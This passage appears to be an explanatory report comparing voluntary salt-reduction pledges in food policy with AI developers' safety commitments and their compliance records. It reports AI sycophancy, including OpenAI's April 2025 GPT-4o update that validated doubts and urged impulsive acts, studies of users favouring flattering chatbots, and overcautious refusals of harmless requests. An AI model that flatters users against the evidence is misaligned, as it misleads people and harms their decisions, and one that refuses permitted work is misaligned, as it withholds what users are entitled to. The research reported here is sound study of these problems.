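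It is much less clear that salt caused the weak sales. The Spokesman-Review's *Campbell’s Putting Salt Back In Soup* says that the low-sodium push had failed to lift sales after several poor winters, not that it had reduced them. That September, Fox Business' *Campbell Soup profit rises as promotions decline* linked a 9 percent fall in American soup sales to a strategy that had raised profits but apparently sent some customers to cheaper brands. The same report says that Campbell restored the salt because of consumer feedback, so taste may well have mattered too.

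The case is a defection only in a loose sense, because it is not clear that Campbell had promised anyone the cuts. It better shows how easily a company can undo a safety improvement it made for commercial reasons. Campbell was not always slow to cut salt. Ndanuko and colleagues found that in Australia, where Campbell was one of the six companies outside the IFBA, it cut average sodium by 126 milligrams per 100 grams in its savoury snacks and by 15 in its soups between 2013 and 2017.

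### The federal targets

The federal government took far longer to act than New York. CSPI's *FDA to food industry* recounts that the group petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for limits on sodium in 1978 and again in 2005, and sued the agency in 2015. The FDA proposed voluntary targets in 2016 and finalised the first set in October 2021. Companies had until April 2024 to meet the targets, which covered 163 kinds of food. If they did, the average American's sodium intake would fall from 3,400 to 3,000 milligrams a day.

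Peter Lurie, CSPI's president, suggested that companies might make changes to avoid stricter rules. He told Medical Xpress (2021) that if the results disappointed, it would be "back to the drawing board", and that mandatory cuts could follow. This warning was a weak backstop because Lurie was a campaigner with no power to impose the cuts.

In August 2024 the FDA called its early results encouraging. FDA's *Sodium Reduction in the U.S. Food Supply 2010-2022* reports that 40 percent of food categories had met their targets or come within 10 percent of them. Sodium had fallen in more than 60 percent of packaged food categories, but among restaurant categories it had fallen in only 35 percent and risen in 49 percent. These figures compare 2022 with 2010, and the final targets were only about a year old in 2022, so most of the change could have come before them.

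CSPI and academic colleagues used the same data to measure the size of the changes. CSPI's *Little evidence of sodium reduction in food supply despite ‘encouraging’ data* reports that the median change across all categories was a 3 percent fall. Sodium rose by at least 25 percent in 11 categories, mostly restaurant foods, and fell by that much in seven.

In a study presented at a conference in July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared products launched before and after October 2021 in nine salty categories, using launches from 2015 to 2025. ConsultantLive's *FDA-Issued Sodium Targets Ineffective in Reducing Dietary Salt Intake* reports that average sodium differed by about 1 milligram per 100 grams between the two periods and increased in four of the nine categories. This is good evidence that companies were not designing new food around the FDA's targets. The study provides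 little evidence about older products, which companies could have reformulated without launching anything.

The FDA published stricter draft targets in August 2024, aiming for an average intake of 2,750 milligrams. The agency's *Sodium Reduction in the Food Supply* still lists them as a draft. As of July 2026, its formal evaluation of the first set was expected later that year. The latest federal step makes cutting salt easier without requiring it. *FDA eases salt-substitute rules amid MAHA push for healthier foods* (Crawford, 2026) reports that a final rule now lets manufacturers use salt substitutes in 139 standardised foods, whose basic ingredients are set by federal rules.

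### Legal maximums in South Africa

In 2013 South Africa became the first country to pass a law limiting sodium in many kinds of processed food, including bread, breakfast cereals, processed meat, crisps and soup powders. The first limits took effect in June 2016 and lower ones in June 2019.

*The Sodium Content of Processed Foods in South Africa* (Peters, Dunford and colleagues, 2017) surveyed packaged foods in the year before the first deadline. About two-thirds of the products covered by the law already met the limits. Companies may have acted early, as British drinks makers did before the levy, but without an earlier survey nobody can tell how many products had always met the limits.

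The two-thirds figure also obscures the results for bread, the most important food. *The implementation of salt reduction strategies should be sped up in Africa* points out that almost three-quarters of the breads in that survey were still too salty. The modelling that persuaded the government to legislate estimated that lower salt could prevent 7,400 cardiovascular deaths, 6,400 of them through bread alone. The survey gives bread and gravy powder equal weight, so it is a poor guide to whether the law will prevent those deaths. It was also done before the deadline, so it can't show how many bakers complied once they had to.

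Whether South Africans now eat less salt is a separate question. Ross, Swart and colleagues (2024), in *Using food composition tables to estimate decreases in sodium intake*, used one set of interviews in which adults aged 18 to 39 in a Western Cape township listed what they had eaten in the past 24 hours. The researchers calculated the sodium in those meals twice, once with food tables from before the limits and once with tables from after. Because the meals stay the same, this method isolates the effect of new recipes but can't detect people adding salt at the table or switching to other foods. Young adults in one township also may not eat like the rest of the country.

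Urine samples avoid these problems. *Leveraging ongoing research to evaluate the health impacts* describes a plan to collect them from 1,200 South Africans before and after the law, and from 1,200 people in Ghana, which had no formal salt policy. The British studies had no such comparison country. Ghana is an imperfect control, though, because diets in the two countries could change for unrelated reasons. The follow-up planned for 2017 was also too early to measure the effect of the stricter 2019 limits.

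### Argentina's high compliance

Argentina's law appears to have a better record. *Monitoring Sodium Content in Processed Foods in Argentina 2017–2018* (Allemandi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 3,674 products and compared the sodium content on the labels of 864 with the legal maximums. More than 90 percent of these complied, though the result depends on manufacturers having measured and declared sodium correctly.

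The law leaves out some very salty foods, including condiments, sauces, spreads and fish products. *Assessing the Policy Landscape for Salt Reduction* notes that small local producers such as bakeries also have only voluntary targets. A mandatory limit is supposed to stop some sellers from undercutting the others, but this one applies to factory bread and not to bread from local bakeries.

The limits may also be easy to meet. Allemandi and colleagues compared 1,375 products with the stricter of two sets of voluntary targets for Latin America and the Caribbean, and almost half exceeded them. *Monitoring sodium content in processed and ultraprocessed foods in Argentina 2022* reports that compliance with the law was already high in 2014. Either companies changed their recipes very quickly or many had little to change. Compliance alone does not show which happened, and it does not measure what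 Argentines eat.

### Comparing pledges with laws

Argentina's 90 percent and the 3 percent of categories that met New York's 2014 targets measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that laws work and pledges don't. Suppose every loaf in a country contains 450 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams. If the government sets a legal limit of 500, every loaf complies on the first day without any baker cutting salt. If it instead sets a voluntary target of 340 and every baker cuts to 360, no loaf meets the target even though sodium in bread has fallen by a fifth.

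A fair comparison would measure the change in sales-weighted sodium, or preferably in people's sodium intake, against a counterfactual. Few of the studies come close. *Voluntary salt-reduction target setting by large food companies*, a 2025 review, nevertheless describes mandatory government policies as generally more effective. It says that only 5 percent of WHO member states have them, which would be about ten countries. CSPI counts 19 countries with mandatory sodium targets, so the two counts probably use different definitions. Either way, there are few laws to study, and governments willing to pass one may also do more about salt in other ways.

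Some countries have made large cuts by working with the food industry. *Are Reductions in Population Sodium Intake Achievable?* gives Finland as the main example besides Britain. In 1972, when Finns ate about 12 grams of salt (4,800 milligrams of sodium) a day, a project to prevent heart disease began in the region of North Karelia. A national effort followed, with clear targets for salt intake and regular monitoring. Daily sodium intake eventually fell to 3,900 milligrams for men and 2,700 for women. That is a far bigger cut than any of the American or Australian schemes achieved, though it took much longer and started from a higher level. Deaths from coronary heart disease and stroke fell by 60 percent between 1978 and 2002, but the programme also tackled smoking and cholesterol, so eating less salt explains only part of that fall.

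## Do users prefer the less safe AI system?

Food companies find it hard to cut salt and sugar voluntarily, partly because many customers prefer the saltier or sweeter product. AI developers face the same difficulty only if users prefer less safe systems. The best-studied case is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or praise them when the evidence doesn't support it. Experiments suggest that people dislike a chatbot that contradicts them, but making an ordinary chatbot more flattering doesn't seem to make it more popular. There is much less evidence about how users respond to other safety measures, such as refusing dangerous requests or delaying a release.

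### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of their answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. The developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

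*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among all the answers the chatbot would otherwise give. Suppose a user believes something false and the chatbot would agree in 40 of 100 answers. If 6 of the 10 highest-scoring answers agree, training the chatbot to imitate those ten makes it agree about 60 percent of the time, up from 40. If only 3 of the 10 agree, the same training makes it more honest.

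The outcome therefore depends on what the raters like, and they may like agreement less than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of these comparisons. In a collection from the AI developer Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in the third collection. It was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made moral claims that the researchers' grading model classed as invalid, they favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap for such claims was close to zero in the other two collections, so people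 may reward flattery more when they are judging answers to their own questions.

Flattery can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### The rise and retirement of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. One of several changes in the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

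OpenAI had warnings before it released the April update to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that the company's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought the update felt "slightly off". But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it without a specific test for sycophancy. Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and that the company overruled it because tests showed users coming back.

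The update lasted four days. After a public backlash, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well in a small test but badly with the public, so a brief test of what users like can mislead even a company that cares only about popularity.

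In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later said some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move their work to the new model. They were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

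The technology site The Decoder, again drawing on The New York Times, reports that OpenAI's head of product declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over competitive pressure. GPT-5 was not connecting emotionally enough with users, and the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes Kashmir Hill, one of the two reporters on the Times story, as writing that making the chatbot safer had come with "less usage". This is the closest thing to evidence that OpenAI lost customers by making the chatbot safer. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways and rival chatbots were improving, so users may have had other reasons to leave.

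OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That share understates GPT-4o's popularity among users who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. It could still be a large number of people, since 0.1 percent of 500 million is half a million.

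Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because the newer model seemed cold. Eight months later, some were still campaigning, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model so others could run it. Outside developers can still build GPT-4o into their products, but Digital Matters expects that to end in January 2027 (*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026).

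These protests are weak evidence that users prefer flattery, because people also object to losing any product they are used to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users complained in similar terms about losing GPT-5.6 and said its replacement was worse. The GPT-4o case is better evidence that a vocal minority can make a developer change its plans within a day.

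### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues released it in 2025 with two experiments, then added a third when they published it in *Science* in 2026. In total, 2,405 people in the United States took part.

In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the agreeing version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it 8 to 9 percent more. They rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher, or 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They also became more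 convinced that they had been right, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, gave similar results.

The main limitation is that both chatbots took a side, so people may prefer support to condemnation without preferring flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often read neutral answers as approval. They also asked participants whether they would come back but did not observe whether participants did.

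Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which favours a chatbot that makes a good first impression.

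Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model, each with different instructions. They first measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one, and how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The last column compares each group's satisfaction, on a five-point scale, with that of the people who used the accuracy-first version.

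| Instructions to the chatbot | Correct after pushback | Accepted the user's assumptions | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 20.3% | – |
| None (the ordinary model) | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.64 |
| Be supportive | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.47 |
| Agree with the user | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.52 |

People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot than with the others, and rated it less respectful. But they rated the two flattering versions no better than the ordinary model. The policy questions had no correct answers, so people had little chance to benefit from the accuracy-first version's accuracy. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked its disagreement or its manner.

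*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a demand for more flattery. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, after talking to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to boost their confidence in their first instinct. People rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later decision, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but if people had wanted much more flattery, they should have rated the more flattering version higher.

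The results of all four studies are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, ordinary chatbots already flatter users about as much as most people want. They also tested 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's first instinct than against it. A developer that made its chatbot much more critical would therefore stand out, like a baker who cuts salt when competitors don't. None of these experiments followed people switching between real products, so nobody knows how many customers that developer would lose.

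Cheng and colleagues found that people rated an AI's replies as higher quality, and were more inclined to return, when it agreed with them. Warm, chatty replies did not significantly raise either measure compared with machine-like ones. A salt substitute preserves some of the taste of salt, but a friendlier tone may not make honest answers more popular in the same way.

Users might also get used to less flattery, as people get used to less salt. In a separate three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. But that feeling grew faster among people who used a flattering one, and they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group.

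### Refusals and delays

Safety measures can also make a chatbot less appealing if they cause it to refuse harmless requests. For example, a crude filter may block a programmer who asks how to "kill" a process, which just means stopping a program. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it listed unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses" among the things users wanted fixed. This confirms that refusals annoy people, but it doesn't show that many of them leave as a result.

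Developers can limit the loss of appeal to users without giving up the protection. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that new filters had cut the success rate of attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous answers from 86 to 4.4 percent. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the model became about 24 percent more expensive to run. Few customers want instructions for a weapon, so most of the lost appeal comes from the filter's mistakes. Flattery is an unsafe behaviour that is harder to remove, because many users enjoy it.

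A cautious developer may also release a model later, or release a weaker one. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when test users liked the model. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives a rough idea of how much appeal to users a developer might lose by waiting. People who didn't know which model they had used were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, than if it ran on GPT-4o. That is a modest gain for a model a year and a half newer, but the chatbots' answers were only about two sentences long, which left little room for the newer model to do better. Programmers who give a model hours of work probably care much more about having the latest one.

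A company that delays a release loses customers only if its rivals don't delay too. Delays therefore suit a collective commitment better than reducing flattery does, because users might still miss the flattery if every company reduced it.

### When the safer system sells

Some safety work makes the product better. In 2022 OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, an earlier model more than 100 times its size, and larger models trained the same way were more truthful than GPT-3. The same kind of training can also produce sycophancy, so it can make a model both safer and more popular only as long as people prefer the safer answers.

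Business customers have good reasons to want honest answers. If a bank uses AI to check contracts, a model that changes a correct answer when an employee mistakenly objects could cost the bank money, and the managers who buy the system are not the people it flatters. In Naveed and Fain's test, the ordinary model was right only 59.6 percent of the time after repeated pushback, which leaves room for a more reliable product. It is harder to show that businesses pay more for safety. Anthropic promotes itself as a safety-focused company and gets most of its revenue from businesses, but many may choose its models because the models write good code.

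Conlon and Schwardmann offer indirect support. Their participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help when a decision had a correct answer, and the ordinary chatbot improved their accuracy on those questions. People evidently value being right as well as being agreed with, at least when they can gain from being right.

Reliability is only part of safety, however. A model that follows instructions more accurately is more useful to both an honest programmer and a criminal planning a cyberattack. Demand from businesses gives developers a reason to fix errors, but much less reason to worry about harm to people who are not their customers.

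The conflict between safety and appeal is sharpest in personal advice, where users can't easily check an answer and may judge it by how it makes them feel. The harm often comes later or falls on someone else, such as a friend the user never apologizes to. In work where users can check the results, they have more reason to prefer the honest model.

Users will hardly notice many other precautions, such as protecting a model from theft or testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. These precautions are unlikely to put customers off the way less salty soup might, but they cost money and can delay a release. Most of AI developers' joint promises concern testing and security, so developers would be tempted to break them mainly to save money and release sooner than a rival.

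## The White House and Seoul pledges of 2023 and 2024

AI developers made their first major collective commitments at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the White House they promised, among other things, to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to protect them from theft. In Seoul they promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit. New laws and an accord that developers signed at the White House in September 2026 have since superseded both pledges, but researchers have had time to check what companies did about them.

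Researchers found public evidence that companies had kept, on average, about half of their promises to the White House. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul pledge had published a framework by December 2025. Neither pledge created a monitor, so these figures come from outsiders reading what companies chose to publish.

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024.

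The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would:

1. have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave (red-teaming), looking for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication
2. share information about dangers with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model
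4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests
7. do research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In July 2023, that frontier consisted of models such as GPT-4. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, pointed out that this excluded new models only as capable as GPT-4. The nearest equivalent in food would be a salt limit only for new loaves saltier than any already on sale.

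It was also unclear whether the threshold would stay at the level of July 2023, in which case it would soon cover most important new models, or rise with the industry, in which case a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test anything. The version for the September signatories set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, so a small developer's next model could be covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4.

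The government presented the pledge as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep it until such rules arrived. The prospect of regulation gave the pledge some backing, but it came with no date or penalty. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which left the pledge in place with even less backing.

### Scoring 16 companies

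*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company stores weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

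For each company and indicator, the researchers searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the researchers found no such document or thought the evidence too thin. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

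The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
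| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The score for watermarks is too high because the researchers automatically gave full marks to the eight companies that made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Leaving out the automatic points lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent.

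The figure for model weights is uncertain for a different reason. The paper's summary gives 17 percent, and the discrepancy comes from whether Palantir receives full marks or none, but weight security ranks last either way.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September signatories (69.0 versus 44.6 percent). Membership or early signing may not have caused the higher scores, because the forum's members include the largest AI developers, which publish more about their models, and some of the later signatories hardly developed models.

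### What a zero can mean

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish what they had done. Suppose one company keeps 80 percent of its promises and publishes evidence for 60 percent of those, which gives it a score of 48 percent. It would rank below a company that keeps half of its promises and publishes evidence for all of those, which would score 50 percent.

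This matters most for model weights. The pledge calls them core intellectual property, so companies have strong commercial reasons to guard them, and describing the defences in detail could help a thief. The low score probably reflects both secrecy and neglect, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of each. Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness could weaken security, but point out that some companies had published something on each indicator.

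A company that scored zero may not have broken its pledge, even if it really did nothing, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model without first establishing that it was powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

High scores have problems too, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers were less willing to accept companies' own claims of success. Salesforce said its rewards for finding security flaws met the fourth commitment, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

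The scorers also had to interpret vague wording. Whether a company has "empowered" its safety team, for example, is hard to judge objectively. Before discussion, the scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, compared with about half for two people guessing at random.

The main limitation of the scores is that they do not measure what the pledge changed. As with salt in British bread, there is no evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Many companies would have described their models' abilities and hired security staff without the pledge, and nobody scored them before they signed.

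### Which promises did companies keep?

If companies mainly kept promises that were cheap, visible or good for business, those promises should have the highest scores. Wang and colleagues did not rate the promises by cost, so which ones were cheap is a matter of judgement. The table shows some of their indicators.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
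| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Do research on AI safety | 12 |
| Have outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Report the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Report the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Red-team for every risk the pledge names | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

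On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published the results of safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Confidentiality does little to justify these gaps because the companies had promised to publish, although the text let them withhold details that would be dangerous to release. Some of the 11 companies that published no safety evaluations may have had no model that the pledge covered, but they still described their models' capabilities.

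The point for joining a forum was also easy to earn, and every company got it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven belonged to a forum that, as far as the researchers could tell, shared information about risks.

But cost does not fully explain which pledges companies kept. Helping citizens to understand AI should be cheap for a large company, yet no company got the point for it. Paying outsiders to report flaws is also cheap compared with training a model, and it works better when the company publicises it, but eight companies scored nothing for it. Even OpenAI missed the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

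Companies did keep some promises that took real work. Of the eight that made audio or images, six sat on the steering committee of an industry body that sets a standard for labelling the origin of content. A watermark is visible proof of good behaviour, and a standard that rivals share puts none of them at much of a disadvantage. A common timetable protected British bakers in a similar way. Eight companies also had outsiders test their models, which takes time before a release but can catch embarrassing mistakes.

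Commercial usefulness therefore fits the scores better than low cost does. The scores cannot show whether a developer would keep the costliest promise it could make, to hold back a profitable model, because the White House pledge did not include that promise.

### The Seoul promise to stop

On 21 May 2024 the governments of Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Seoul pledge, including Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

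In the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company made three main promises. The company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. It would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories also reaffirmed most of the White House pledge.

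Each company set its own thresholds, just as the members of the International Food and Beverage Alliance began with separate sodium goals. Under the text, the thresholds should take account of advice from "trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company that fears falling behind can still choose a high threshold and keep its promise without ever having to stop.

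The Seoul pledge was more open about its exceptions than the White House one. Companies agreed to explain publicly how they were carrying it out, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the public benefit. They could also change their approach later if they gave reasons.

### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

Many companies missed the deadline or did only part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

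By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed such policies. The 12 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight signatories had not published a framework: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

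*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also gives the number as eight, but the figure comes from METR, so it is not an independent count. At least two of the eight, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

A published framework may not contain everything the company promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the Seoul promise requires all three, fewer than a third of the signatories had put it fully in writing. On a more lenient reading, a commitment to halt either development or release would be enough, since the wording is "develop or deploy".

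The result also fits the pattern in the White House scores. Publishing a document takes little effort and helps a company's reputation, and 12 companies did it. Fewer wrote down a condition that could require them to abandon a model. Changing the document is also easier than following it, and by July 2026 four of those six companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

All three Chinese signatories were among the eight without a framework. Zhang and colleagues note that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed separate safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The companies promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Chinese law already requires security assessments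 before many public releases, so these companies may have tested more than they published.

### The ratings of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent behaviour. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about. The experts judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, but chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average of the grades, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F.

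The table compares the results with those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and adds what each company did about the Seoul pledge.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Published |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Published |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Published |
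| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | Did not sign |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | Signed, not published |

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, but most of the changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The institute had also added an expert to the panel and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

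xAI's fall is larger, but it too is hard to interpret. The company did not return the survey for the first time since the first edition, so the experts had less to go on. They may have seen worse safety, less disclosure or both.

Signing the Seoul pledge was a poor predictor of a company's rating. Among the signatories, Z.ai scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which never signed. xAI scored lower than Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral scored lower than both non-signatories. They did so despite a small advantage, because the pledge is one of the 37 indicators. This is a weak test because there are only two non-signatories, but the result resembles the Australian finding that members of the food alliance did no better on salt than other companies.

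Some of the indicators measure something other than safety. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A company could decline to do either and still be careful about safety.

The leading companies did much better at sharing information than at preparing for AI that might escape human control. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, but none of them got more than a D+ for preparing for loss of control. Part of the reason may be that publishing information is easier than working out how to control such systems. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, so a poor grade there doesn't necessarily mean that a company has broken a promise.

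The experts also criticised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI for retreating from earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

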